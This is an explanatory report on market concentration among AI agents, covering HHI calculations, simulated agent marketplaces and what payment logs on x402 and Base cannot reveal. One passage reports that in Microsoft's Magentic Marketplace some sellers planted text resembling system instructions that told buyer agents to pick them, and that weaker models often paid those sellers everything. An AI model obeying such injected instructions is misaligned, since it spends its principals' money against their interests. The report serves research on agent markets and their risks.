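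If all the sellers in a market rent the same model on the same terms, none of them gets a cost advantage from the model and their shares should become more equal. But they all pay the same supplier. With ten equal sellers, the HHI is 1,000 among the sellers and 10,000 among the companies that supply their models. If eight sellers instead rent from one company and two from another, the supplier HHI is 6,800. Chipmaking can also be concentrated if the model companies all run on one manufacturer's hardware.

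There is some evidence of concentration at this level. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that a few models and a few applications dominated use on OpenRouter, even though it offered hundreds of models.

A model supplier may also sell agents that compete with its customers' agents. It could then give these rivals slower responses, shorter input limits or fewer features without raising its price. Besanson's model compares what the supplier gains by winning over its rivals' customers with the fees it loses if the rivals leave.

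As a simplified example, suppose the supplier earns 0.5 cents on each job its own agent does and 0.2 cents on each job it supplies to a rival with 100 customers. If the supplier slowed its service to the rival, ten of those customers would switch to the supplier's agent, and the supplier would gain 3 cents. But if the rival moved to another model company and kept its customers, the supplier would lose 20 cents. Slowing the rival down is therefore profitable only if the chance that it leaves is below about 13 percent. Software that lets an agent switch easily between models makes this strategy less attractive.

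Besanson suggests that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives to do this. Anthropic's incentive is weaker overall but stronger in programming, where Claude Code competes with products that run on Anthropic's models. These rankings rest partly on judgement and don't measure what any company does. The model also has only one supplier, whereas Besanson counts three major ones in the real market.

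A companion paper on competition policy, also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), points out that outsiders can't easily see whose requests a supplier processes first, and that a supplier can explain differences in service by citing capacity or safety. Payment records don't help much, since a payment to a research agent doesn't show which company's model did the work.

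## Do markets of AI agents concentrate in experiments?

Markets of AI agents concentrate in some experiments and spread out in others, depending largely on how buyers choose between sellers. Most buyers went to the same seller when they saw every price at once, but buyers usually took the first offer when offers arrived one after another. In another experiment, where 25 agents hired one another, trade became less concentrated over time. No experiment has changed only sellers' costs, so none has tested whether a small cost advantage grows into a dominant share, as it can in the logit model.

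### One agent, many jobs

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or spends the round training. The platform ranks bids by reputation and price:

score = reputation^0.6 × (client's budget ÷ bid)^0.4

If one agent has a reputation of 0.8 out of 1 and asks for the client's whole budget, a rival with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid less than 65 percent of the budget to beat it. Good work raises an agent's reputation, which helps it win the next job. The formula assigns the jobs, so no agent controls access to work the way the elected leaders did in Zhang and Shang's energy worlds.

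Each agent also has a capacity, the number of jobs it can do in a round. If a round has 16 jobs and each agent can do only one, the leader gets at most about 6 percent of the work, but if the leader can do all 16, it may get everything.

Researchers tested for market concentration with 100 agents in 20 runs. The agents were simple programs that chose their actions at random, not language models. When capacity was high, the agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the jobs. Concentration was highest when all the jobs were of one type, with a Gini coefficient of 0.70. With 64 types, the coefficient was 0.24, because agents earn a separate reputation for each type. No agent had a better strategy than the others, so small early differences in luck and training probably grew through reputation.

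A second experiment put eight language models and two simple programs in one market for ten runs of 100 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got the largest share, 15.0 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick got the smallest, 3.7 percent. These average shares give an HHI of about 1,150, compared with 1,000 for ten equal sellers. But this is poor evidence that markets of language models stay competitive, because each agent could do only three jobs a round and the platform listed up to 16, so no agent could get much more than a fifth of the market.

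GPT-OSS-120B won mainly by bidding low. Its average winning bid was 55 percent of the client's budget, while GPT-5's was 74 percent. AI-Work doesn't charge agents for computing, so its low bids didn't come from lower costs.

### Habit and late entry

Unlike in AI-Work, where everyone sees the same reputations, users in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* rely on their own experience. Ten simulated users ask competing AI models factual questions. A correct answer makes a user more likely to choose the same model again, although it sometimes tries another. The users follow this simple rule and aren't AI agents. Nobody pays for answers, so price and cost play no part.

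The simulation covered two scenarios. Each began with six models and added a seventh halfway through its 200 steps.

| | Qwen3 enters late | DeepSeek V3.2 enters late |
|---|---|---|
| HHI before entry, six models | 1,941 | 3,177 |
| HHI after entry, seven models | 2,430 | 3,789 |
| Qwen3's share after entry | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2's share after entry | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Qwen3 scored highest on the questions. If the models' shares had been proportional to their scores, it would have received 28.9 percent of the questions and the HHI would have been about 1,800. When Qwen3 was present from the start, it received twice that share. Habit probably increased its advantage, since a user who keeps getting correct answers from one model has little reason to try the others.

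Qwen3's share was over a third smaller when it arrived late, but DeepSeek lost no share by arriving late. A new competitor's arrival also didn't make either market less concentrated. But with one set of shares per scenario and only ten users, a few lucky early answers could have affected these results considerably.

### Buyers that chase low prices

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies markets where sellers know more than buyers, as mechanics and doctors often do. Four buyers and four sellers, all running on GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, but only the seller could tell which. A big treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem. A small treatment cost 2 and solved only a small problem. A buyer received 10 if the treatment worked and paid the seller either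 way. A dishonest seller could therefore supply the small treatment and charge for the big one.

Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets in each of 16 conditions. The conditions differed in the sellers' instructions, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether buyers could verify which treatment they had received. The measure of concentration was the average number of buyers per active seller, counting only sellers with at least one buyer that round. It was 1.5 to 1.6 in an earlier experiment with people under nearly the same rules, and 2.5 to 4.0 with agents. At 4.0, one seller served every buyer. In the condition with no special instructions, no recognisable sellers and no verification, about three buyers traded in an average round, and nearly all of them went to one seller.

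Agents paid less than people in 14 of the 16 conditions. In the condition just described, the average price was 4.66 among agents and 5.35 among people. But the cheap treatment was often inadequate, and sellers in that condition gave the small treatment to almost every buyer with a big problem.

All the sellers had the same costs, so differences in cost can't explain the concentration. The buyers chose mainly by price and were copies of one model with the same instructions, so if one preferred the cheapest seller, the others probably did too. A market whose buyers ran on several models might be less concentrated.

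The measure also treats each round separately. If all four buyers chose the same seller within each round, but that seller changed from round to round, the HHI would be 10,000 in every round and could be as low as 2,500 over the whole experiment. The results show that these buyers crowded onto the same sellers within rounds, but not that any seller stayed dominant across them.

In Erlei and Meub's markets, letting buyers recognise sellers lowered concentration in seven of the eight pairs of otherwise identical conditions. In AI-Work, reputation raised concentration. This may be because AI-Work's reputations are public, which directs every client to the same agents. Erlei and Meub's buyers knew only how a seller had treated them personally, so they could come to prefer different sellers.

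### Fast sellers

In Erlei and Meub's markets, buyers saw all four prices together. When offers arrive one at a time in a conversation, speed can matter more than price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study this kind of trade. Customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an offer. The largest markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and each experiment had five runs.

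Every model tested favoured the first offer it received. First offers won 60 to 100 percent of sales, and third offers often won almost none. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some settings. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed. But when GPT-4.1 hired a contractor, first offers won 60 percent of sales and third offers won 13.3 percent, which is only a 4.5-fold advantage. Those percentages would fit 9 and 2 sales out of 15, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

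A preference for fast replies leads to concentration only if the same seller is usually fastest. Suppose three identical sellers compete for buyers that always accept the first offer. If one seller always replies first, the HHI is 10,000. If the order is random, the HHI approaches 3,333, the lowest possible value with three sellers. Bansal and colleagues measured which offers buyers chose but not how market shares developed, and their agents didn't learn from earlier sales.

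Speed can also hurt the seller with the lowest costs, because faster inference often costs more and a rival that pays for it could take some of that seller's sales.

The two experiments suggest that price sensitivity depends on the design of the marketplace as well as on the agents. Agents may compare prices closely when they see them in a list, while a series of offers lets them accept one before seeing the rest. In the logit model, the same price gap would then give the cheaper seller a larger share when the same agents buy from a list than when they receive offers one at a time.

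When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, most models still contacted only a few businesses. Customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Sellers can also win trade by deceiving agents. In experiments, some businesses added text to their descriptions that looked like system instructions and told agents to choose that business. Weaker models often sent all their payments to such a business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost never misled. A market could therefore concentrate around a seller that offers neither low prices nor good quality.

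### Why trade spread out in Diagon

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market where every agent both buys and sells work. It had 25 agents, five from each of five model families: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and GPT. Each agent had one of five skills, such as coding or data science. The main experiment consisted of ten runs of 24 rounds each.

A round works like this:

1. Each agent receives tasks from its principal and offers them to the market. It isn't allowed to do them itself.
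2. Other agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a plan.
3. The buyer chooses a seller by price, plan and reputation.
4. The seller picks a model to do the work and pays for the inference.
5. The buyer inspects the result and pays between half the agreed price and all of it.
6. The buyer returns the work to its principal and collects a reward.

Liu and colleagues report that the trading network became more connected and less concentrated over time. Pairs of agents that bought from each other accounted for far more than the 8 percent of links expected by chance. Some model families gradually became net sellers and others net buyers. Wealth was more evenly distributed than in runs where agents did their own tasks, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 compared with 0.42. The market also produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task, after computing costs.

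Several factors plausibly kept any one agent from taking over. The tasks required different skills, which also reduced concentration in AI-Work. Every agent received tasks from its principal, so an agent that sold nothing could still profit from work it bought. Buyers had reputations as well as sellers, and agents that had paid a larger share of the agreed price tended to finish richer (correlation 0.44), though this doesn't establish that paying well made them richer.

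It is less clear what became less concentrated. In their list of measures, Liu and colleagues define concentration over pairs of trading partners. If one seller did all the work for the other 24 agents in equal amounts, the HHI would be 10,000 among sellers but only about 417 among pairs. Lower concentration among pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that sellers' shares became more equal.

### The cost of deciding

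Trade in Diagon isn't free to arrange. Agents use model tokens to bid, choose a seller, inspect the work and decide what to pay. This deliberation costs about the same for a large contract as for a small one:

gain from a contract = number of tasks × (reward − execution cost) − cost of deliberation

Suppose a task pays 5 cents and costs 1 cent to do, and deliberating over each contract costs 10 cents. A contract for one task loses 6 cents, while a contract for ten similar tasks gains 30 cents. Liu and colleagues tried contracts of one, five and ten tasks. They found that single-task contracts weren't viable, even though rewards were five times a baseline model's cost for easy tasks and more for hard ones. They therefore used ten-task contracts throughout.

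This complicates the expectation that agents will make transaction costs negligible. An agent can find and check a supplier far more cheaply than a person can, but checking may still cost more than the task is worth. A one-cent purchase over x402 avoids most of this cost because the seller posts a fixed price and nobody bids. In Diagon, each contract incurs the cost regardless of who the seller is, so the cost favours larger contracts rather than larger sellers.

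### Revealing the model family

In one version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues told agents which model family they were dealing with. Agents preferred partners from their own family, and trade between families fell sharply. This was the largest effect of any rule they changed. Neither the quality of the work nor agents' wealth improved overall.

This could create small monopolies that would not show up in market-wide figures. Each family had five agents and five skills, so it probably had one specialist in each skill. An agent that bought only within its family would then have a single specialist to choose from for most tasks, even if none of the 25 agents had a large share of all trade.

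### What replacing agents does to the result

Every six rounds, Diagon removes the poorest agent and adds a copy of the richest, with the same model and skills. Over 24 rounds, this replaces up to four of the 25 agents.

Removing the poorest agents can lower measured inequality even if trade itself does not. Suppose 25 agents hold $0, $1, $2 and so on up to $24, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.35. Replacing the four poorest with newcomers who hold $12 each lowers it to 0.23, a larger change than the difference between 0.42 and 0.33 in the experiment. The drop would be smaller if the newcomers started with less money.

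Liu and colleagues say that the runs without trade used the same agents and the same way of carrying out tasks, but they don't say whether the poorest agents were also replaced in those runs. If they weren't, the replacement rule could account for much of the difference in inequality.

Copying the richest agent can also make trade look less concentrated. If a seller with 30 percent of the market splits its business equally with its copy, their combined contribution to the HHI is 450, down from 900 for the original alone. In a real market, the same owner would probably run both agents and still have 30 percent. Copying also makes the successful agent's model family more common, so concentration by family may rise as concentration by agent falls.

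When Liu and colleagues replaced three agents every three rounds, six times the normal rate, both the quality of work and agents' wealth fell substantially. They didn't test a market with no replacement, which would be a more useful comparison.

### Stronger models and better terms

Anthropic's Project Deal didn't measure concentration. Participants had only their own belongings to sell, so no seller could take over the market. The project does provide evidence on whether a stronger model gets better terms, which is one step in the argument that successful agents can use their earnings to become more successful.

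In two of the four markets, each participant had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all four markets, Opus agents paid $2.45 less than Haiku agents for the same item when buying and got $2.68 more when selling. These differences were about 12 and 13 percent of the average price, $20.05. In one case, a broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

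Anthropic acknowledges that some of the price advantage may come from finding better opportunities rather than from bargaining. The evidence that Opus made a given item more likely to sell is weaker, since the difference was about seven percentage points and not statistically significant.

The participants didn't notice the gap. They rated deals by the two models almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. If customers can't tell which agent served them better, a stronger agent may earn them more money without attracting more customers.

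Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. In AI-Work, by contrast, GPT-5 agents told to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead got about 1.5 times the market share of GPT-5 agents with standard prompts. Planning is more useful over 100 rounds of competition than in a single sale.

### Has anyone varied cost alone?

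None of the six studies varied cost alone. The table compares their results and the most likely source of any advantage.

| Study | Agents and runs | Result | Likely source | Sellers' operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* | 100 random programs, 20 runs | Gini of 0.70 with one job type, 0.24 with 64 | Capacity and public reputation | Not included |
| | 8 language models and 2 programs, 10 runs | Largest share 15% | Low bids, held back by capacity | Not included |
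| *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* | 7 models, 10 simulated users, 2 scenarios | HHI of 2,430 and 3,789 | Quality and habit | Not included |
| Erlei and Meub | 8 agents, 15 markets per condition | 2.5 to 4.0 buyers per active seller | Similar buyers choosing by price | Same for all sellers |
| Bansal and colleagues | Up to 400 agents, 5 runs | First offer won 60 to 100% of sales | Speed | Not included |
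| Liu and colleagues | 25 agents, 10 runs | Concentration fell over time | Varied skills, mutual trade and possibly replacement | Differed along with quality |
| Anthropic | 69 agents, 4 markets | Better prices for the stronger model, concentration not measured | Capability | Not included |

Diagon comes closest to testing the effect of cost because sellers pay for their own inference and can profit by choosing a cheaper model. But a cheaper model may also do worse work, and the agents differ in skill and model family. If one agent gains market share, the cause could be its costs, its plans, the quality of its work or its reputation.

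A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give all the agents the same model and skill, charge one of them 8 percent less per model token, and switch off replacement. Over enough runs, any lasting difference between that agent's market share and the average of the others would then come from cost. Diagon already lets researchers change the cost formula. Repeating the test with different capacities, and with prices shown together or one at a time, would show when a small saving matters.

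## What can transaction logs not show?

A transaction log can't show who controls the accounts in it, which AI models the agents run on, or what the parties offered, promised or swapped without making a payment.

A log can therefore mislead an observer even if it includes every payment. But some patterns stay hidden simply because people check entries one at a time or see only part of the log. Adding up all the entries fixes that but can't supply information that nobody recorded.

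### Normal entries, unusual totals

Suppose a company checks every payment its agents make for timber reports, and each one has the right price, an authorised buyer and a seller that delivered. All the payments would pass even if 90 percent of the money went to one seller, because market share cannot be measured from a single payment. Adding up the payments by seller would reveal the concentration.

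*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that some risks arise from how AI models interact, so testing each model separately can't reveal them. The paper has no experiments of its own, but it cites simulated markets in which agents that behaved well individually came to charge more than the competitive price.

Dividing the log among several observers creates the same problem. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 45 customer-service agents are split into three groups, each with its own monitoring team. Every team reports normal operations, and nobody sees the pattern across all 45 agents. Something similar could easily happen with spending. Suppose each team raises an alarm when its agents spend more than $1,000 a day with one seller. If each group spends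 $900 a day with the same seller, no alarm goes off, although the company is spending $2,700 a day. The company could fix this by combining the three logs it already has.

Separate companies can't do this so easily. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses the term *population-scale monitoring gap* for cases where a company can see everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern across companies that those agents may be part of. If a thousand companies' agents all switch to the same seller on one day, each company sees one ordinary change of supplier. The operator of a shared marketplace could see all thousand switches, but the open web has no such operator. Even companies willing to share their logs may be unable to join them, for instance if one identifies a seller by name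 and another by wallet address.

This gap results from how companies divide up their records, so the argument for it doesn't depend on any particular case. But the argument provides no basis for estimating how often important patterns go unnoticed.

### One log, three levels of concentration

Suppose an observer has the whole market's log and adds it up correctly. Ten seller accounts each have 10 percent of sales, so the HHI is 1,000. The observer can't tell from the log that six of the accounts belong to one principal, or that nine of the ten run on one company's models and the tenth on another's.

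| Sales grouped by | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Ten of 10% | 1,000 |
| Owner | One of 60%, four of 10% | 4,000 |
| Model supplier | 90% and 10% | 8,200 |

The log is the same in all three rows. American merger authorities would consider this market highly concentrated if they measured it by owner, since 4,000 is well above their threshold of 1,800, but not if they measured it by account.

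Of the three figures, the HHI by owner best measures power over prices, because a principal with six accounts can raise all six prices together. The HHI by model supplier indicates how much the market depends on one company. If the larger supplier had an outage, nine of the ten sellers might stop work, even though the supplier doesn't set their prices.

Grouping accounts can only raise the HHI. If two accounts with shares *a* and *b* turn out to have the same owner, the increase is

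(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

Each pair of 10 percent accounts with the same owner adds 200 to the HHI by owner. Six such accounts form 15 pairs, which add 3,000, and nine form 36 pairs, which add 7,200. As long as no account has several owners, the HHI by owner is at least as high as the HHI by account. In this example, the log only narrows the HHI by owner to between 1,000 and 10,000.

Something similar happened on x402, but among the facilitators that process payments rather than the sellers. Ling and colleagues found that 30 facilitators submitted payments on Base from 129 addresses. The HHI calculated by address was 292, which would normally indicate a very competitive market. But the addresses ranked fourth to twelfth each carried between 3.24 and 3.26 percent of the payments. Independent companies would be unlikely to have such similar shares, whereas one operator's software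 could easily produce them by dividing its traffic evenly. The largest facilitator handled 63.5 percent of payments, which alone puts the HHI by facilitator above 4,000.

### Who controls the accounts?

Hidden common ownership can conceal a dominant seller, as in the example, or a dominant buyer. On Base, 112 wallets made half of all x402 payments. When Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets by likely operator, three groups accounted for more than half. Hidden common ownership can also conceal wash trades.

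Grouping wallets by who first funded them can misidentify their owners. A company that provides wallets to many independent customers may fund them all from one account, which makes the customers look like a single owner, while an owner who funds wallets through different exchanges looks like several. The three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 were detected by their behaviour rather than by a common funder, as their first money came from two exchanges, Binance and Gate.

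These uncertainties change the results somewhat. If Ling and colleagues count only the linked groups supported by at least two independent kinds of evidence, the share of payments on Base that stayed within the same wallet or linked group falls from 85 to 72 percent.

Several sellers can also share one account, which makes a market look more concentrated than it is. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined 669 reviews of agents on Base that each pointed to a specific x402 payment. All but one of the payments went to the same escrow contract, which holds the buyer's money until the seller has done the job. An observer who treated each receiving address as a seller would calculate an HHI of about 9,970. The contract later pays the sellers, but the deposits carry no job number, so an observer can't match individual deposits to payouts. The payout addresses also don't match the wallets that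 agents declare in the registry.

Similarly, agent registries may not show who runs an agent, because some platforms register agents that other people run. The same study found that 1 percent of wallets owned 58.5 percent of the registered agents on Ethereum and 54.9 percent on Base. But an account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 to different addresses.

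Reid and colleagues cite figures on common ownership from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They write that it had over 1.5 million agents but that researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals, and they treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities. The original source, Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, is less precise. Wiz, a security company, gained access to Moltbook's database in early 2026 and found an average of 88 registered agents per listed owner. Wiz doesn't report tracing each agent to a person, and the site couldn't check whether an "agent" used AI at all. Anyone could register millions of them with a simple loop. Within days, the site's own count had passed 1.6 million, according to Fortune (2026).

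The Moltbook figures are good evidence that accounts can greatly outnumber the people behind them, but they reveal little about concentration. Moltbook is a social network, not a market, and an average of 88 accounts per owner could occur at very different levels of concentration. If 1.5 million accounts had equal sales and were split evenly among 17,000 owners, the HHI by owner would be less than 1. If one of those owners held 60 percent of the accounts, it would be at least 3,600.

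### Which models do the sellers run on?

Payments don't identify the seller's model, so a log may not show that a market depends on one model supplier. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open web, no company that deploys agents can see how much everyone else relies on the same models. A seller can also change models without changing its wallet, so an observer who identified the model correctly may soon be wrong.

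Missing model names could also hide trading blocs based on model family. In Diagon, the laboratory market in which 25 agents hired one another, agents that knew their partners' model families preferred to trade with agents from their own family. The researchers could detect this because they had assigned the models. A log of payments between 25 unlabelled wallets might show that some wallets traded together unusually often, but it would not show whether a shared model family was the reason.

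### What did the parties offer and agree?

A payment of 15 USDC for the long timber report looks the same in the log whether the research agent charged a fixed dollar price, a compute-indexed price or a compute-denominated one. If prices follow the cost of inference over many payments, a fixed dollar price becomes less likely, but the log still can't show which of the other two the agent used. A payment log therefore can't establish that agents have adopted compute as their unit of account.

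This problem already affects x402 on a tiny scale. On Base, 11 payment addresses advertised "upto", an option for variable prices. Together they had earned $1,041, including $286 earned by the four that advertised no other option. Ling and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the other $755 came from variable prices, because payments at fixed and variable prices leave the same record.

Access to the agents' messages would help, but it might not settle the question. Bisconti and colleagues argue that when agents develop their own meanings, records become harder to interpret even if no data are missing. If two agents agree on a price of "three standard jobs", an observer could read the whole conversation and still not know whether a standard job is an amount of inference, a sum of money or a type of report.

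Transaction logs also omit rejected bids. Suppose a buyer pays 1.24 cents for a short answer. A rival may have offered 1.25 cents, or it may have offered 1 cent and lost because the buyer always accepts the first offer. The buyer may also have asked nobody else. Records of completed sales aren't enough to tell close competition from habit or exclusion. Collusion can also go unnoticed. If ten sellers took turns winning, with the other nine deliberately bidding too high, each would have a tenth of sales and the HHI would be 1,000, which is low enough to seem reassuring.

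Sellers that never make a sale don't appear in the log. Of the 811 payment addresses that Coinbase's catalogue listed for Base, 187 had never received a payment. Leaving out such sellers doesn't affect the HHI, because a market share of zero adds nothing to it, but it can change the Gini coefficient a great deal. Two sellers with equal sales have a Gini coefficient of 0 and an HHI of 5,000. Including eight more sellers with no sales raises the Gini coefficient to 0.8 and leaves the HHI at 5,000.

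### Costs, barter and debt

A log contains prices but not production costs, so it can't show why a seller is winning. An agent that charges 1.2 cents may spend 1.15 cents on inference and make a small profit, or it may spend 1.5 cents while its owner covers the loss until rivals give up. The sales records could be identical in both cases, although the agent has a cost advantage only in the first.

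Payment logs do not record barter. If two agents exchanged timber data for translations every day, the log would show neither the trade nor that each agent had specialised. In the energy worlds, agents exchanged votes for puzzles without payment.

Agents may be able to barter computing power. Wiz found OpenAI API keys in private messages between Moltbook agents. An API key is a code that lets software use a paid account, so whoever receives one can run inference at the account holder's expense. Wiz doesn't report that the agents got anything in return, so this isn't evidence of barter. But agents can transfer access to compute without a payment, even though providers tie inference quotas to accounts. If agents regularly accepted keys in exchange for work, compute would become a means of payment, and the payment log wouldn't record it.

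Transaction logs can leave out a network of unpaid debts. Suppose agent A owes B $100, B owes C $100 and C owes D $100, all for work already done. No money has moved, so the log is empty. If A can't pay B, B may be unable to pay C, and C may then be unable to pay D. Logs can also understate how much agents trade. If one agent owes another $10 and is owed $9, and they settle only the difference, the log shows a $1 payment for $19 of trade.

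### What happens on other platforms?

A log from one platform may not show how concentrated the wider market is. If two equally large platforms each have five equal sellers, the HHI is 2,000 on both. The combined HHI is 1,000 if the ten sellers are all different companies, but 2,000 if the same five companies sell on both platforms. An observer can't tell which is true without matching sellers across the platforms.

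This kind of overlap is common on x402. Coinbase's catalogue contained 10,681 listings that accepted payment on the Solana blockchain, and all but 30 also accepted payment on Base. Ling and colleagues conclude that these are the same sellers offering one service on two networks. Adding the two blockchains' seller counts would therefore exaggerate the number of competitors. A fall in sales on one blockchain might mean only that customers had started paying on the other.

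### How far do public blockchains help?

Public blockchains partly address these objections because their payment records are unusually complete. Anyone can download every USDC transfer on Base, with the amount, the time and both addresses, whereas card networks and banks keep their records private. The blockchain also includes transfers before and after a purchase, which allowed Ling and colleagues to identify four groups of wallets whose hubs had moved $779,489, all of it within the groups. The incoming payments could have looked like ordinary revenue in the hubs' own sales records.

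A blockchain entry proves that someone with the right key authorised a transfer of a specific amount between two addresses at a specific time. Observers can therefore calculate exactly how much each address sent and received, and prove that some payments went in a circle.

A log entry does not show who held the key, whether the payer was an AI agent, or whether the seller delivered anything. It also doesn't show whether the payment used x402, so Ling and colleagues had to rely on outside lists of known facilitators. If they had instead counted every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted a payment of this type, their total from the same record would have been $42.3 billion rather than $44.1 million.

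A closed loop of payments can prove that wallets are linked, but wallets with no visible link may still share an owner. Analysts can therefore use a public blockchain to find some hidden concentration, but not to confirm that a market with many accounts is competitive.

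## What should be measured across the whole market?

To detect emergent structures, an observer should measure four things across the whole market: which unit sellers set prices in, how concentrated sales are, who trades with whom, and how wealth and work are distributed. Researchers have used most of the measures for the last three in experiments or on payment data. The test for pricing units comes from research on international trade, and no one is known to have tried it on agents. All of these measures can also change for harmless reasons, which an observer has to rule out.

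### Which unit do prices stay fixed in?

Ordinary competition can make agents' prices follow the cost of compute even if every seller quotes in dollars rather than units of compute. Suppose a research agent charges 10 cents for an answer and spends 8 cents of that on inference. If inference gets 20 percent cheaper, the agent's cost falls to 6.4 cents. Its rivals save just as much and cut their prices, so the agent soon has to charge about 8.4 cents.

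When the price of compute changes, quotes in money and quotes in compute diverge until sellers revise them. Suppose one agent quotes 10 cents and another quotes 20 compute units worth half a cent each. If compute gets 20 percent cheaper overnight, a unit is worth 0.4 cents, so the second quote falls to 8 cents while the first stays at 10.

| Quote | Price before the fall | Price the next morning |
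|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 10 cents, or 20 units | 10 cents, or 25 units |
| 20 units | 10 cents, or 20 units | 8 cents, or 20 units |

The price in the second row falls to 8 cents immediately, even though the seller hasn't changed its quote. The seller in the first row may also cut its price, but only by posting a new quote. It is therefore more precise to check which number stays fixed between revisions.

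To apply it, an observer records sellers' quotes alongside an index of compute prices and picks out periods when the index moved sharply. For each quote that stood throughout such a period, the observer checks which amount stayed the same:

compute-fixed share = sales at prices fixed in compute ÷ sales at prices fixed in either unit

An observer who sees only the dollar amounts that buyers paid can't tell directly whether a lower price was a revision. But as long as a quote stands,

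dollar price = *a* + *b* × price of one compute unit

where *a* is the part fixed in dollars and *b* is the number of compute units. For a pure dollar quote, *b* is 0, and for a pure compute quote, *a* is 0. Suppose a report costs $12 when a unit costs $1, and $10.80 when a unit costs 80 cents. Those two prices imply that the seller charges $6 plus 6 units. If the unit then rises to $1.10, the report should cost $12.60. A seller that revises its dollar price by hand is unlikely to match such predictions again and again.

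For purchases that take seconds, a seller whose software recalculates a dollar price for every customer could look the same as one with a compute-indexed price. Longer jobs provide better evidence because the seller can't revise a price the buyer has already accepted. If inference gets more expensive before the bill is due, the buyer owes the agreed sum under a dollar price and more under a compute-linked one. Only the wording of the quote can distinguish a compute-indexed price from a compute-denominated one.

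### What trade economists found

Exporters face a similar choice of unit. A Japanese company selling to an American shop can fix its price in yen or dollars, and the exchange rate may move before the next revision. Economists measure the effect on the buyer as *pass-through*:

pass-through = percentage change in the buyer's price ÷ percentage change in the exchange rate

If the price of compute replaces the exchange rate in the calculation, the quote of 20 units has a pass-through of 100 percent immediately. For the quote of 10 cents, pass-through is zero at first and 80 percent once the seller cuts the quote to 8.4 cents.

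In *Currency Choice and Exchange Rate Pass-through*, Gopinath, Itskhoki and Rigobon (2010) studied American imports. Even counting only prices that sellers had changed, they found an average pass-through of 25 percent for goods priced in dollars and 95 percent for goods priced in other currencies. According to their slides, economists had generally assumed that the two groups would behave alike once sellers revised their prices.

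They attribute this to sellers choosing their currency, which means the groups differed to begin with. *Dominant Currencies*, a study of exporters, found a similar pattern. Small firms that imported nothing tended to price in euros, their own currency, and passed on nearly all of the change in the exchange rate. Large firms that imported many of their inputs more often priced in dollars or other foreign currencies and passed on less.

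Agents that spend most of their income on inference would probably have the strongest reason to quote prices in units of compute. They would also pass on more of any change in the price of compute, whichever unit they used. High pass-through after a change in compute prices can therefore help identify sellers that might adopt compute units, but it doesn't show that they have.

Trade economists also record the invoicing currency separately. *Patterns of Invoicing Currency in Global Trade in a Fragmenting World Economy* (Boz, Brüggen and colleagues, 2025) compiles these records for 132 countries from 1990 to 2023. *Global trade invoicing patterns* (Brüggen, Georgiadis and Mehl, 2025) reports that the dollar and the euro account for over 80 percent of global trade invoicing. It describes the dollar as a global *vehicle currency*, meaning that traders use it even when neither of them is from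 the United States. Compute would play a similar role only if agents used it to price other things, so measurements of how much trade agents price in compute should exclude sales of inference and chip time.

The number of price revisions is a weaker clue. In *ClawCoin*'s simulations, agents that quoted in dollars revised their prices about four times as often as agents that quoted in ClawCoin. Sellers who rarely revise their quotes while compute costs swing may be using a compute unit, but they may also be inattentive or have margins wide enough to absorb the swings.

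A rising compute-fixed share would be good evidence of a new unit of account, especially if it rose among sellers with different owners and software. The share could also rise simply because a popular toolkit started quoting prices in compute by default and its users didn't change the setting.

### How concentrated are sales?

An observer should calculate the HHI of sales three times, grouping sellers by account, by owner and by model supplier. To do this, the observer needs to know the seller and amount of every payment, the owner of every account and the model behind every sale. A rising HHI by owner could mean that one seller is gaining power over prices, that a small rival has closed, or that the observer has just discovered that two accounts have the same owner.

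The HHI depends heavily on who counts as a participant. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) measured how concentrated ownership is of UNI, the token of the crypto exchange Uniswap. This was not a market of agents, but the calculation is the same. Three defensible rules for whom to count gave very different HHIs: 872 for all holders, 109 without the issuer's own holdings and the tokens taken out of circulation, and 2,336 for only those addresses that had sent or received UNI in the past 90 days.

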